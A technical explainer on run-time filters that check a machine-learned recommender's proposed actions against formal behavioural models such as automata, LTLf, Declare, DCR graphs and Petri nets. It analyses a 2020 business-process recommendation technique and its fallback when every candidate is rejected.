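# Filtering a learned recommender's candidate actions through a formal model at run time, and what to do when all are rejected

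## Background: a learned recommender, a formal model and the filter between them

A run-time filter sits between a machine-learned predictor and the people or machines that act on its output. The predictor proposes one or more next steps. The filter checks each proposal against a formal model of permitted behaviour, discards those that break a rule and passes on the best of the rest. If it discards them all, a separate fallback rule decides what to recommend or do instead. Such filters exist for office procedures, cars, robots and software agents driven by language models. Closely related devices are called supervisors, execution monitors and shields.

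### Why a predictor recommends forbidden steps

Business processes are the clearest example. A company's software logs every step of every purchase order or support ticket, and a neural network trained on that log can forecast how a running case will continue. *Prescriptive* process monitoring also recommends actions. The literature review *Machine learning in business process management* (2024) describes its aim as steering the process towards an optimisation objective.

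The network estimates the probability of the next activity given the activities so far, and training adjusts it until its output mimics the log. The training objective contains no rules, so if staff sometimes skipped a mandatory approval, the network learns the skip as one more pattern in the data. Even a rule that staff always followed is learned only as a strong regularity.

Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025) measured how noise in the training data affects a network's compliance with known rules in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*. They took three public event logs, mined rules that most traces in each log satisfied (39 rules for a log of sepsis cases), and removed every trace that broke a rule. Then they corrupted the training data by swapping activity labels at random. With 10% of events altered, a network trained only to imitate the sepsis log satisfied all the rules in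 85.0% of its predicted traces. With 40% altered, the rate fell to 58.9%. The rates for the other two logs were higher at that noise level, at 90.5% and 79.6%.

The noise was artificial, so these figures are not estimates of how often a deployed recommender goes wrong. At 40% noise, only 4.4% of the sepsis training traces still complied, so the network did surprisingly well not to reproduce most of the errors in its training data. Adding a penalty for rule-breaking to the training objective raised compliance from 58.9% to between 92.4% and 100%, depending on the variant and the weighting. Such a penalty makes violations less likely but cannot rule one out in any given case.

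A recommender that optimises time or cost has a further problem, because a forbidden shortcut is often the fastest or cheapest route. *Prescriptive Business Process Monitoring for Recommending Next Best Actions* (Weinzierl, Dunzer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a purchase order with a five-hour deadline. Two activities have already taken an hour each. The most likely continuation is activity D and then activity E, which take two hours each and would make the order an hour late. Going straight to E would finish the order in four hours, which is better on time alone, but D is mandatory.

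### The basic loop

A filter leaves the predictor unchanged and checks its output against a *behavioural model*, a formal description of which event sequences the rules permit. A *candidate* is an action, or a sequence of future actions, that the predictor proposes. The *prefix* is the sequence of events that has already happened in the current case. A *suffix* is a proposed or predicted sequence from now to the end of the case.

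1. Observe the prefix and work out which state it puts the behavioural model in.
2. Generate candidates from the predictor.
3. Check each candidate by running the model onwards from that state, and reject any candidate that breaks a rule.
4. Issue the best candidate that passes, ranked by probability, cost, time or whatever else the recommender optimises.
5. If no candidate passes, apply the fallback.
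6. When the next event occurs, add it to the prefix, update the model's state and go back to step 1.

Step 5, the fallback, needs particular care. If it issues the predictor's first choice, it lets through an action that the filter has just rejected. Stopping instead is harmless in an office but may be dangerous in a moving car. Step 6 has to use the event that actually happened, which may differ from the recommended one because a clerk can ignore advice.

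### Traces, automata and temporal logic

A *trace* is the complete sequence of events in one case. In a process log, each event is a triple of activity, case number and timestamp. Cutting a trace ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩ after event k gives the prefix ⟨e₁, …, eₖ⟩ and the suffix ⟨eₖ₊₁, …, eₙ⟩. Many rules concern only the order of the activities, and checking those rules doesn't require the timestamps.

An *automaton* checks whether a trace complies. It consists of a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and event. The automaton processes the trace one event at a time, and the trace complies if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

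Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives a two-state automaton for the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and stays there until a file read moves it to "file read", where every event except a send is allowed. Because the state records only whether a file has been read, the check at each step is a table lookup. If the diagram also includes a destination for the forbidden send, that destination is a *failing state*, from which no continuation can satisfy the rules.

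State diagrams become tedious once there are many rules, and linear temporal logic offers a more compact notation. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the version for sequences that end, usually written LTLf. It adds temporal operators to ordinary "and", "not" and "if … then":

- X φ (*next*): there is a next event, and φ holds there.
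- φ U ψ (*until*): ψ holds now or at some later event, and φ holds at every event before that one.
- F φ (*eventually*): φ holds now or at some later event before the trace ends.
- G φ (*always*): φ holds now and at every event up to the end.

Mezini and colleagues use the formula G(a → F b) as their running example. It means that whenever a happens, b must happen later, before the case ends. If a stands for recording an invoice and b for clearing it, the formula forbids closing a case while an invoice is outstanding.

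Software can translate any LTLf formula into an equivalent automaton. The automaton for this formula needs two states: "nothing outstanding", which is the start state and accepting, and "b outstanding", which is not accepting. Event a leads to "b outstanding", b leads back to "nothing outstanding", and any other event c leaves the state unchanged.

Suppose the prefix is ⟨c, a⟩, so a b is still required. The candidate "close the case now" fails, while "c, then b, then close" passes. The candidate "b, then a, then close" fails even though it contains a b, because no b follows the second a.

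Formulas taken from textbooks on programs that run forever can change meaning on finite traces. For example, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often on an infinite trace, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last event.

### Safety rules and liveness rules

A *safety* rule requires that a bad thing never happens, and a *liveness* rule requires that a good thing eventually happens. More exactly, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every violating trace has a prefix that no continuation can repair. "The water tank never falls below one litre" and "a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds" are both safety specifications.

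"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety rule, because the drone may always arrive later, so no finite stretch of flight proves a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", makes it a safety rule, because a violation is certain if the drone has not arrived when the 30 minutes are up.

The distinction determines what a filter can veto and when. The automaton for "activity a never occurs" has a failing state, and a filter that looks only one action ahead can block the step that leads there. The automaton for "activity a occurs at least once" has no failing state, so a one-step filter can only reject closing the case too early. If the candidate is a complete suffix, the filter can check either rule by testing whether the last state is accepting. De Giacomo and Vardi accordingly call the word "liveness" not fully appropriate for finite traces,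 because liveness rules in the strict sense are those that no finite run can settle.

### Verifying, monitoring and intervening

*Model checking* takes place before deployment. A program examines every possible behaviour of a design and establishes whether a rule always holds. Schneider observes that a rule proved this way does not need to be enforced at run time.

Attempts to verify a system often fail. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) mentions designs too large to analyse and third-party components that arrive without source code. A neural predictor that samples its output is also difficult to verify because it typically gives every possible sequence some probability, however small. In that case, it is impossible to prove that the predictor alone will never produce a forbidden sequence.

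*Run-time monitoring* checks only the run in progress, not all possible runs. It raises an alarm when that run breaks a rule, but someone else has to respond.

*Run-time enforcement* intervenes when a running system would break a rule. Bloem and colleagues illustrate it with traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and may be far too complex to verify. Three rules matter most: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for an interval before green passes from one road to the other. The first two rules concern only the present moment, but the third requires a record of the past. An automaton with three ordinary states and an error state covers all three rules, and a small circuit built from it corrects a forbidden output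 in the same time step. Certification can then focus on the circuit, or on the procedure that generates it, rather than on the controller.

What an enforcer can see and control limits how it can intervene. Schneider proved that a mechanism that only watches a system's steps and halts the system before a violation can enforce only safety rules. For example, it can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. It also cannot enforce some safety rules, such as a fixed limit on how many seconds anyone waits for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program is halted.

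A filter on recommendations has an advantage over Schneider's monitor because it can check several proposals before anyone acts on them. If a proposal is a full suffix, the filter can also check the proposed future events. But a compliant suffix guarantees a compliant case only if the actual events follow it.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the work on filters concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error instead of from a log. The usual mathematical setting is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each transition. At each step t, the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward rₜ. It learns a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected value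 of the return Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone in the wind. From one cell of the map, flying north takes the drone to the intended cell with probability p and into a building with probability 1 − p. The agent must try actions to find out what they do, so it can crash while it learns. Even after training, a penalty for crashing does not guarantee a safe policy. In the article's demonstration, the agent without a shield learned to take the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, at a relatively high risk of collision, much as the purchase-order recommender prefers to skip activity D.

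### Where the idea came from

Filtering actions through a formal model predates the neural networks it is now used to check. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham treated the system under control as a generator of event sequences and built a supervisor from an automaton that recognises the desired ones. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. The problem is therefore to find the largest set of desired sequences that a supervisor can enforce. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, they wrote that the model's main advantage is that it separates what the system does by itself from the control imposed on it. Run-time filters keep this separation, with a learned predictor in place of the system under control.

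In 2000, Schneider applied automata of this kind to computer security, terminating a program when it was about to commit a violation. Hardware can rarely be shut down this way, so the shield that Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015 must correct a wrong output immediately. It changes as little as possible so that the design keeps its other functions. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the shield to reinforcement learning, where it either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

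Weinzierl and colleagues came to the problem in 2020 from business process simulation, and they cite none of these earlier works. Their technique checks candidate suffixes against a process model, but unlike a shield, it does no advance computation to ensure that a safe action remains available. When every candidate fails the check, it recommends the predictor's most likely next activity.

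## A complete example: recommending the next activity in a business process

Weinzierl and colleagues wanted to save time or money on cases in progress without skipping mandatory steps. For the purchase order that would finish an hour late, they propose an extra activity, "Remove payment block", which takes an hour and shortens activity E from two hours to one. They put the new total at five hours, just within the deadline, but the durations they list add up to six (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1), so the order would still be late. The error doesn't affect their method, which is to search for a continuation faster than the predicted one and check it against a process model before recommending its first step.

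The technique is a good running example because it has all the parts of the basic loop. It also has two exits that bypass the check.

### Two models trained on past cases

The technique learns two models from the event log. One is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in a memory. At each step it predicts the next activity and the value of a key performance indicator (KPI) for that activity, such as its cost or duration. The technique adds an artificial "End" event to every logged case so that the network also learns when cases finish. Running the network repeatedly predicts the complete suffix, meaning the rest of the case's events, with a KPI value for each. The technique makes these forecasts only once a case has at least two events.

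The other is a nearest-neighbour model that stores the suffixes of the logged cases. Given a predicted suffix, it returns the k most similar stored suffixes, which are the candidates.

Each candidate therefore really happened, but in another case with a different history. One rule for purchase orders forbids changing the price after goods have arrived. The suffix "change the price, receive the goods, pay the invoice" obeys this rule if no goods have arrived yet, but breaks it if a first delivery is already in the warehouse.

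The similarity measure looks weak. The nearest-neighbour model represents each activity by an integer, for example 2 for "Concept", 3 for "Accepted" and 5 for "End". A distance calculated directly on these codes makes "Concept" more similar to "Accepted" than to "End" merely because of the numbering. The measure is meant to capture semantic similarity between suffixes, but the paper describes no step that would correct for the numbering.

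The technique also needs a behavioural model. The paper uses a DCR graph, which specifies rules between activities instead of showing every permitted path, but other notations would also work.

### One decision in numbers

The paper's worked example is an application that has gone through "Create Application" and "Concept" at a cost of 20 each, for a total of 40 so far. The network predicts that it will continue with "Accepted" (20), "Validating" (40) and "End" (10). This suffix adds 70, which brings the predicted total to 110.

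The threshold in the example is 100. (Experts can set it, or it can come from the log, for instance as the average cost of a case.) Because 110 exceeds 100, the technique looks for alternatives and retrieves the k = 3 nearest suffixes:

| Candidate suffix | Cost of the suffix | Total for the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End (10) | 10 | 50 | Fails the simulation |
| Validating (20), Accepted (10), Validating (10), End (10) | 50 | 90 | Passes and wins |
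| Accepted (20), Validating (40), End (10) | 70 | 110 | Loses on cost |

The technique sorts the candidates by total and simulates each one from the current state of the process model. The candidate with the lowest total, which closes the case at once, fails. Another candidate, with a total of 90, passes, so the technique recommends its first activity, "Validating".

The paper does not show the process model for this example, but presumably nobody may close an application before validating it. As with the purchase order, the forbidden shortcut is the cheapest option, here because closing the case at once avoids the cost of further work.

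The candidate with a total of 110 is identical to the network's own prediction. If the candidate with a total of 90 had also failed, the technique would have checked this one next and, if it passed, recommended "Accepted" even though its total is above the threshold. This can happen because the threshold only determines when a search starts and doesn't limit what the search can return.

The technique keeps only the first activity of the winning suffix. It adds "Validating" to the prefix, discards the rest and predicts again. Suppose the network now predicts "End" at a cost of 10. The total is 40 + 20 + 10 = 70, which is below the threshold, so the technique recommends closing the case without running a simulation. Yet the suffix that had just passed the check still included "Accepted" and a second "Validating" after this point. The paper does not continue the example this far, but its procedure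 allows this outcome.

### The four exits

A decision can end in four ways:

| Situation | What the technique issues | Check against the process model |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted total is within the threshold | The network's most likely next activity | None |
| The total exceeds the threshold, and the prefix already breaks a rule | A call for an intervention | The prefix fails |
| The total exceeds the threshold, and at least one candidate passes | The first activity of the best passing candidate | The activity passes as part of a complete suffix |
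| The total exceeds the threshold, and every candidate fails | The network's most likely next activity | None for the activity itself |

The paper does not specify what the intervention consists of, but an alert is a sensible response to a case that has already gone wrong. However, the technique examines the prefix only after the total has exceeded the threshold. If a clerk skips an approval and this keeps the total within the threshold, no alert follows.

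When every candidate fails, the technique uses an *unchecked fallback*, recommending the predictor's own output even though it has not passed the check against the process model. That output may still follow the rules, because the simulation tests only the neighbours of the predicted suffix, which include the suffix itself only if the log contains an identical one. Even if a suffix fails, the failure may come at its last step and its first step may be harmless. Still, the failure of all k neighbours suggests that the prediction they resemble may also break a rule, and the technique does not take this into account.

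The paper also mentions that its technique cannot recommend an activity absent from the training data. Suppose a company adds a new mandatory approval to its process model. No suffix in the old log contains the approval, so every candidate fails for a case that still needs it. The technique then recommends whatever the network predicts, without checking it, and the network has never seen the approval either. Until the company retrains both models, the new rule has no effect on the recommendations for those cases.

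The exit for totals within the threshold probably matters more, because it is likely to be the most common. In their experiments, the authors set the threshold at the average duration of a case. A few very slow cases usually pull such an average up, so more than half of all cases tend to finish below it. Let b be the share of decisions with a predicted total within the threshold, and let r be the share of the remaining decisions at which every candidate fails. Leaving aside prefixes that already break a rule, the share of recommendations that go out unchecked is

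b + (1 − b) · r.

With invented values of b = 0.6 and r = 0.1, that comes to 64%. Even a perfect supply of candidates (r = 0) would leave 60% unchecked.

The design is defensible because a raw prediction mostly imitates what staff would do anyway. The technique therefore leaves normal cases alone and uses the simulation to limit the damage that its own optimisation might do. This does not guarantee compliance. Weinzierl and colleagues write in their abstract that the simulation serves "to ensure the control-flow conformance of the recommended actions", but later in the paper they describe it more accurately as a way to reduce the risk of nonsensical recommendations.

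The recommended activity is certain to be the first step of a permitted way to finish the case only if a candidate passes the check. At the two exits where the system issues the raw prediction, compliance depends on what the network learned from the log. A builder could easily close most of this gap by checking every activity against the process model before issuing it, whatever the predicted total, but the system would then need a better fallback for activities that fail.

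### The experiment

The prototype was tested on two real logs. The helpdesk log comes from the ticketing system of an Italian software company and has 4,580 cases, 14 activities and 226 distinct sequences of activities. The other log records purchase orders at a maker of paints and coatings and comes from the BPI Challenge 2019, a process-mining competition. To limit computation, the tests used only sequences of up to 30 events from a random 10% sample of this log, which left 24,900 cases, 32 activities and 3,255 distinct sequences.

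They wrote a DCR graph for each log, and the paper lists the most important rules. In the helpdesk process, nothing may happen after "Closed", "Resolve ticket" must come before closing, and once "Assign seriousness" has occurred, someone must take responsibility for the ticket. In the purchasing process, "Create Purchase Order Item" may happen only once, nobody may change the quantity or price after the goods have arrived, and goods receipt, invoice receipt and clearing of the invoice must eventually follow each other.

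Two thirds of the cases, chosen at random, were used for training and the rest for testing. The KPI was throughput time, the time from the start of a case to its end. The experiments used k = 5, 10 and 15. The baseline was an LSTM predictor, published by Tax and colleagues in 2017, that forecasts the next activity but does not recommend one. The two methods were compared on deadlines and on similarity to the real cases.

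The paper defines the "in-time value" as the percentage of cases that could meet the time threshold, so a higher value should be better. Yet it lists "lower in-time values" among the advantages of its technique. For the purchasing log with k = 15, it reports a value of 0 for prefixes of eight or more events, which by its definition means that none of those cases met the threshold.

The plotted values are most likely the share of cases that *miss* the deadline. The paper describes the recommendations as more in time than the baseline and also praises the low values, which makes sense only if the values count late cases. If the printed definition is right, the technique made more cases late. The discussion does little to settle this, because the sentence that should contrast the two logs compares the purchasing log with itself. The results appear as curves, and the 0 is the only in-time value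 in the text. The paper points to its source code, which should show what was counted.

On the favourable reading, the technique produced fewer late cases than the baseline for most prefix lengths in the helpdesk log. In the purchasing log, it did so for most prefixes of eight or more events. The average case in that sample has about four events, so this result applies to unusually long cases. The paper's text does not give enough information to estimate the size of the improvement in either log. The paper also reports that the recommended sequences do not seem to end earlier than the baseline's, and suggests that a few sequences without a recognisable end may be distorting the averages.

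The evaluation used logged cases, so no real case ran faster. A log records only what happened after the action that staff took, so the evaluation assumed that staff follow every recommendation and that each recommended activity has the KPI value it had in the retrieved suffix. The cost example shows how misleading this can be. The chosen suffix contains every activity in the predicted suffix plus a second "Validating", and it is cheaper only because those activities happened to cost less in some other case. At the costs that the network predicted for this case (20 for "Accepted", 40 for each "Validating", 10 for "End"), the chosen suffix would bring the total to 150, above the 110 that triggered the search. Picking the best of 5, 10 or 15 retrieved suffixes favours those whose values were low by chance, and the evaluation counts those low values as improvements due to the technique.

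Other papers share this problem. In *Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, Kubrak, Milani and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 papers on methods that recommend interventions in running cases. They called for validation in real-world settings and for intervention policies that take causality into account.

The Damerau–Levenshtein distance measures how far the recommendations were from the real cases. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of adjacent items that turns one sequence into another. The recommendations were closer to the real cases than the baseline's predictions were for prefixes of up to four events in the helpdesk log and four to fourteen events in the purchasing log. A higher k reduced the distance in the helpdesk log but made little difference in the purchasing log.

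A low distance may not be desirable in a recommender that is supposed to improve on what staff did, and it doesn't show compliance. If the real sequence for the late purchase order was A, B, D, E, skipping the mandatory activity D gives A, B, E, which is one deletion away. Adding the permitted "Remove payment block" gives a sequence one insertion away, so the metric scores the forbidden shortcut and the permitted alternative the same.

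The paper suggests that the process model helps make up for the network's limited accuracy, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it includes no run with the simulation switched off. *From predictive to prescriptive process monitoring* (Weinzierl, Zilker et al., 2020) had already tested an earlier version without the simulation against the most frequently cited next-event predictor, and found the earlier version's recommendations more useful to process participants. The later paper does not compare the two versions, so the filter's contribution remains unknown.

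The paper also doesn't report how many recommendations broke a rule. It gives no *fallback rate*, the share of decisions at which every candidate fails, and no *intervention rate*, the share at which the filter changes or blocks the predictor's first choice. It also omits the share of decisions that stayed within the threshold and the share of logged cases that satisfied the DCR graphs. If that last share was low, many candidates would have failed and the technique would often have used its unchecked fallback. The experiment therefore tests the technique as an optimiser but doesn't measure its reliability as a filter.

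### Later work

*Predictive Business Process Deviation Monitoring* (Weinzierl, Dunzer and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, combines deep learning with conformance checking, which compares recorded cases with a process model. The method forecasts inserted and missing events and works best for processes with few variants. It could in principle warn about cases within the KPI threshold, which the 2020 technique does not check, but its warnings are learned estimates and do not block any activity.

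*Towards Automated Business Process Redesign in Runtime Using Generative Machine Learning* (Harl, Zilker and Weinzierl, 2024) outlines a way to redesign processes while they run. Its preliminary evaluation covers the first step, in which a learned system predicts a process model. A filter needs rules that do not depend on the predictor's training data, so a person would have to review a predicted model before the filter could check recommendations against it.

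The group's 2024 survey, *Machine learning in business process management*, summarizes the 2020 technique in one sentence. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) has a list of Weinzierl's publications that runs into 2026. It includes work on workarounds, explanations of predictions, fairness and transfer learning, but no title suggests a direct successor to the filter.

De Leoni, Dees and Reulink (2020) consider only next activities that are possible in a transition system, a map of states and steps built from the log. This limits the recommender to steps that have precedents. But the map also includes any violations that staff committed in the past, so it cannot replace a separate statement of the rules.

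Searching large logs for similar suffixes takes a lot of computing. Madad (2026), in *Efficient Distance Pruning for Process Suffix Comparison in Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, gives a figure of nearly 89 hours for about 150,000 suffixes. Madad's remedy is to calculate the distances from every suffix to a few reference suffixes, called pivots. For suffixes x and y and a pivot z, the triangle inequality guarantees that

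d(x, y) ≥ |d(x, z) − d(y, z)|.

If x is 2 away from the pivot and y is 7 away, then x and y are at least 5 apart, so a search for neighbours within a distance of 4 can skip the pair. The search still returns the same suffixes as a full comparison. With this method, a batch of 500 suffixes takes about 2.5 hours. All 300 batches would take 750 hours if run one after another, so on these figures the gain depends on running many in parallel.

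Madad, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Suffix Prediction for Recommendation via Latent Retrieval over Process Graphs*, retrieve several complete suffixes directly from the prefix, rather than predicting one suffix first. They argue that several futures may be plausible after the same prefix, and that a single-output method hides the alternatives. The 2020 technique has a similar problem because all its candidates are neighbours of one predicted suffix. If that prediction omits a mandatory step, its nearest neighbours probably omit it too, so all k candidates can fail.

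Madad and colleagues can then pick the retrieved suffix with the best KPI value. When they prepare the log, they keep only complete cases that satisfy the compliance rules of the process. This removes bad examples from the candidates, but a run-time check is still needed because a suffix from a fully compliant case can break a rule when it follows a different prefix, as with the price change on an order whose goods have already arrived.

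## Writing the rules as a model that a machine can check

A filter can enforce a rule only after someone has written it in a formal notation. The three main helpdesk rules from Weinzierl and colleagues' experiment are good practice: nothing may happen after a ticket is closed (C), assigning a seriousness level (S) means someone must take charge of the ticket (T), and the ticket must be resolved (R) before it is closed.

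### Petri nets

A *Petri net* is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. Its state, called the *marking*, is the number of tokens in each place. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. A *workflow net* is a Petri net with one starting place and one final place, in which every place and transition lies on a path from the starting place to the final place.

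A workflow net for the helpdesk could begin with S, which puts one token in front of T and another in front of R. T and R can then fire in either order, and C needs a token from each. This net permits exactly two sequences, ⟨S, T, R, C⟩ and ⟨S, R, T, C⟩. The three rules permit many more, such as ⟨R, C⟩ for a ticket whose seriousness nobody assessed.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, call the first kind of model, such as a Petri net, closed, because it forbids whatever the diagram leaves out. A declarative model is open, because it allows whatever no rule forbids. The difference matters because most models are incomplete. An omission in a closed model causes a *false block*, the rejection of a compliant candidate, while a rule missing from an open model lets a violation through.

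A net suits a process with a fixed route, because each marking shows directly what can happen next. A net that covered all 226 sequences in the helpdesk log would probably be unreadable. Weinzierl and colleagues favour declarative models because such models don't have to define the whole process.

Expressive power is rarely the deciding factor. In *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) translate any well-formed workflow net into an equivalent set of declarative rules, using only three types of rule. A net is well-formed here if no place ever holds more than one token and the net is *sound*, meaning that every case can finish, no tokens are left over when it does, and every transition can fire in some reachable marking.

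### Declare templates

*Declare* is a declarative language whose rules are instances of a few dozen templates, each with a formula in temporal logic. Templates that refer to the past need three more operators. O φ (*once*) means that φ holds now or held at some earlier event, Y φ (*yesterday*) means that φ held at the previous event, and φ S ψ (*since*) means that ψ held at some point and φ has held at every event after it.

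| Template | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Response(a, b) | G(a → F b) | After every a, a b must follow |
| Precedence(a, b) | G(b → O a) | b may happen only after an a |
| Alternate precedence(a, b) | G(b → Y(¬b S a)) | Every b needs an a of its own beforehand |
| Absence(a) | ¬F a | a never happens |
| At most one(a) | G(a → ¬X F a) | a happens no more than once |
| Not coexistence(a, b) | ¬(F a ∧ F b) | a and b never happen in the same case |

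The second helpdesk rule is Response(S, T) and the third is Precedence(R, C). The first is G(C → ¬X true), meaning that no event follows a C. Declare's End(C) template isn't equivalent to the first rule, because its formula, G F C, only requires the last event to be a C. It would accept ⟨C, S, C⟩, in which someone works on a closed ticket and closes it again. It would also reject every case that ends without closing, which the original rule doesn't.

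### DCR graphs

*Dynamic condition response graphs* (DCR graphs) describe a process by its activities and the relations between them. *DisCoveR* (Back, Slaats and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers developed the notation after finding Declare too limited for some industrial cases. Software built on DCR graphs runs in more than 70% of Danish central government institutions.

The state of a DCR graph is again called a marking, but here it consists of three sets. The *executed* activities have happened at least once, the *pending* ones still have to happen, and the *included* ones are currently part of the process. Five relations govern how the marking changes:

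- **Condition** from a to b: b can happen only if a has happened or is not included.
- **Response** from a to b: whenever a happens, b becomes pending.
- **Include** and **exclude** from a to b: when a happens, b enters or leaves the process.
- **Milestone** from a to b: b cannot happen while a is both included and pending.

An activity that happens joins the executed set and stops being pending. A case may end when no included activity is pending.

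For the helpdesk, the obvious graph has a response from S to T, a condition from R to C, and exclusions from C to all four activities. This graph has a hole. In the sequence ⟨S, R, C⟩ nobody takes charge of the ticket, yet the graph accepts it, because closing excludes T and an excluded activity no longer counts as an obligation. A milestone from T to C closes the hole. With it, the case ⟨S, R, T, C⟩ runs as follows:

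| Event | Executed | Pending | Included | Possible next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | S, T, R, C | S, T, R |
| S | S | T | S, T, R, C | S, T, R |
| R | S, R | T | S, T, R, C | S, T, R |
| T | S, R, T | none | S, T, R, C | S, T, R, C |
| C | S, R, T, C | none | none | nothing |

At the start, the condition blocks C because nobody has resolved the ticket. After R, the condition no longer applies, but the milestone still blocks C until someone takes charge. None of the three rules requires a ticket to be closed, so the graph also accepts a case that stops after T. A modeller who wants every ticket closed can make C pending from the start.

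A filter can run a DCR graph directly by updating its three sets, or a Petri net by updating its tokens, without first translating either into an automaton.

### From several rules to one automaton

Declare rules need to be translated into automata. The automaton for Response(S, T) has two states, "nothing owed" and "T owed". The automaton for Precedence(R, C) has the states "unresolved" and "resolved", plus a failing state that it enters if C occurs while it is "unresolved". The automaton for the closing rule has the states "open" and "closed", plus a failing state that it enters if any event occurs while it is "closed".

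The *product* automaton runs all three automata at once. Each of its states combines one state from each automaton, and it accepts a trace only if all three accept. Of the 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, ten contain a failing state. Two more describe a closed ticket that nobody resolved, which cannot arise without already breaking a rule, so six combinations remain.

In one of these six, the ticket is closed and resolved but T is still owed. None of the three automata is in a failing state, but the combination is a failing state of the product, because only T could satisfy the response rule and the closing rule forbids every event. A filter that uses the product can block C while T is owed, so it needs no counterpart to the milestone.

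De Giacomo and colleagues call the automaton for one rule a local monitor and the product of these automata a global monitor. In their example, customers who pay for a registration must eventually get a ticket, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. If a customer pays and then cancels, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, so neither local monitor reports a violation. The global monitor reports one as soon as the customer cancels, because the two rules can no longer both be satisfied.

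The drawback of the product is that it can be very large. Suppose a process has n rules of the form G(aᵢ → F bᵢ), all with different activities. Any subset of the obligations can be outstanding, so the automaton needs 2ⁿ states to track them. Twenty such rules need 1,048,576 states. Minimisation doesn't help, because each subset requires a different set of later events. Rules that share activities or exclude one another, like those of the helpdesk, often produce far fewer states.

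A filter that checks only complete suffixes can avoid building the product. It runs the small automata side by side and passes the suffix if all of them accept at the end, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rules. A filter that checks one action at a time needs the product, or an equivalent search, to detect traps like the one above. It can build the product's states as cases reach them, but it must still search ahead from each one to check whether the case can finish.

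### Adding data values and deadlines

The rules so far concern only the order of activities. A helpdesk might also want someone to take charge of *critical* tickets *within four hours*, and that person to be *different* from whoever assessed the ticket. Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti (2015), in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, extend the Declare templates to cover such cases. Their version of the response rule is

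G(∀x. ((A ∧ φₐ(x)) → F_I (B ∧ ∃y. φ_c(x, y)))).

Here x and y are the data recorded with A and B. The activation condition φₐ determines which occurrences of A trigger the rule (only critical tickets). The correlation condition φ_c compares the two events (different people), and I is the permitted time interval (zero to four hours).

Such conditions make rules more precise, which reduces false blocks. Without φₐ, the four-hour deadline would apply to every ticket. Conditions can also assign work to roles. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (Rebmann, Kampik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Absence rule that forbids "Enter invoice" only when the person's role is not accounts payable.

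The extended logic makes the rules much harder to analyse. Burattin and colleagues note that many reasoning tasks in it are undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves them in every case. A builder may therefore have no general way to establish whether a set of such rules contradicts itself. Checking a finished trace is still efficient, taking quadratic time at worst, and Burattin and colleagues tested their algorithms on artificial logs of up to five million events.

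A compromise is to let rules make comparisons only with constants. *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (2021) restricts Declare in this way so that the rules still fit an automata-based method and can be combined with Petri nets that carry data. "The ticket is critical" is allowed, but "a different person takes charge" is not, because it compares two events.

Data conditions also require the predictor to supply times and data values, because a suffix of activity names alone cannot be checked against a four-hour deadline. The verdict is then only as reliable as those predictions.

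### Where the rules come from

Experts usually write the rules by hand. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, reviewed 46 studies published up to 2017 and found that most of the methods relied on manual work to select the relevant documents, resolve ambiguities and extract the rules. The studies had no common language for specifying laws or processes. Most did not involve the legal specialists who would have to use the method, and most did not cover what happens when a law changes.

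Rebmann and colleagues try to reduce this work by extracting rules from reference models, which are published templates of good practice for processes such as procurement. These models describe what a well-run company should do, so the rules don't reproduce one company's bad habits, but they may not fit its circumstances. For example, a rule that goods must arrive before the invoice is wrong for a company that has agreed otherwise with its supplier. A large collection of models yields tens of thousands of rules, so the method first selects those that appear relevant to the company's log.

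A third source of rules is the log itself. The DisCoveR algorithm of Back and colleagues looks for patterns that hold in every logged case. If activity *b* followed every *a*, the algorithm adds a response from *a* to *b*. If no case contains *a* twice, it adds a rule that *a* excludes itself after its first occurrence. The method is fast and accurate by the usual standards. In a 2019 contest, its models classified 96.2% of test traces correctly.

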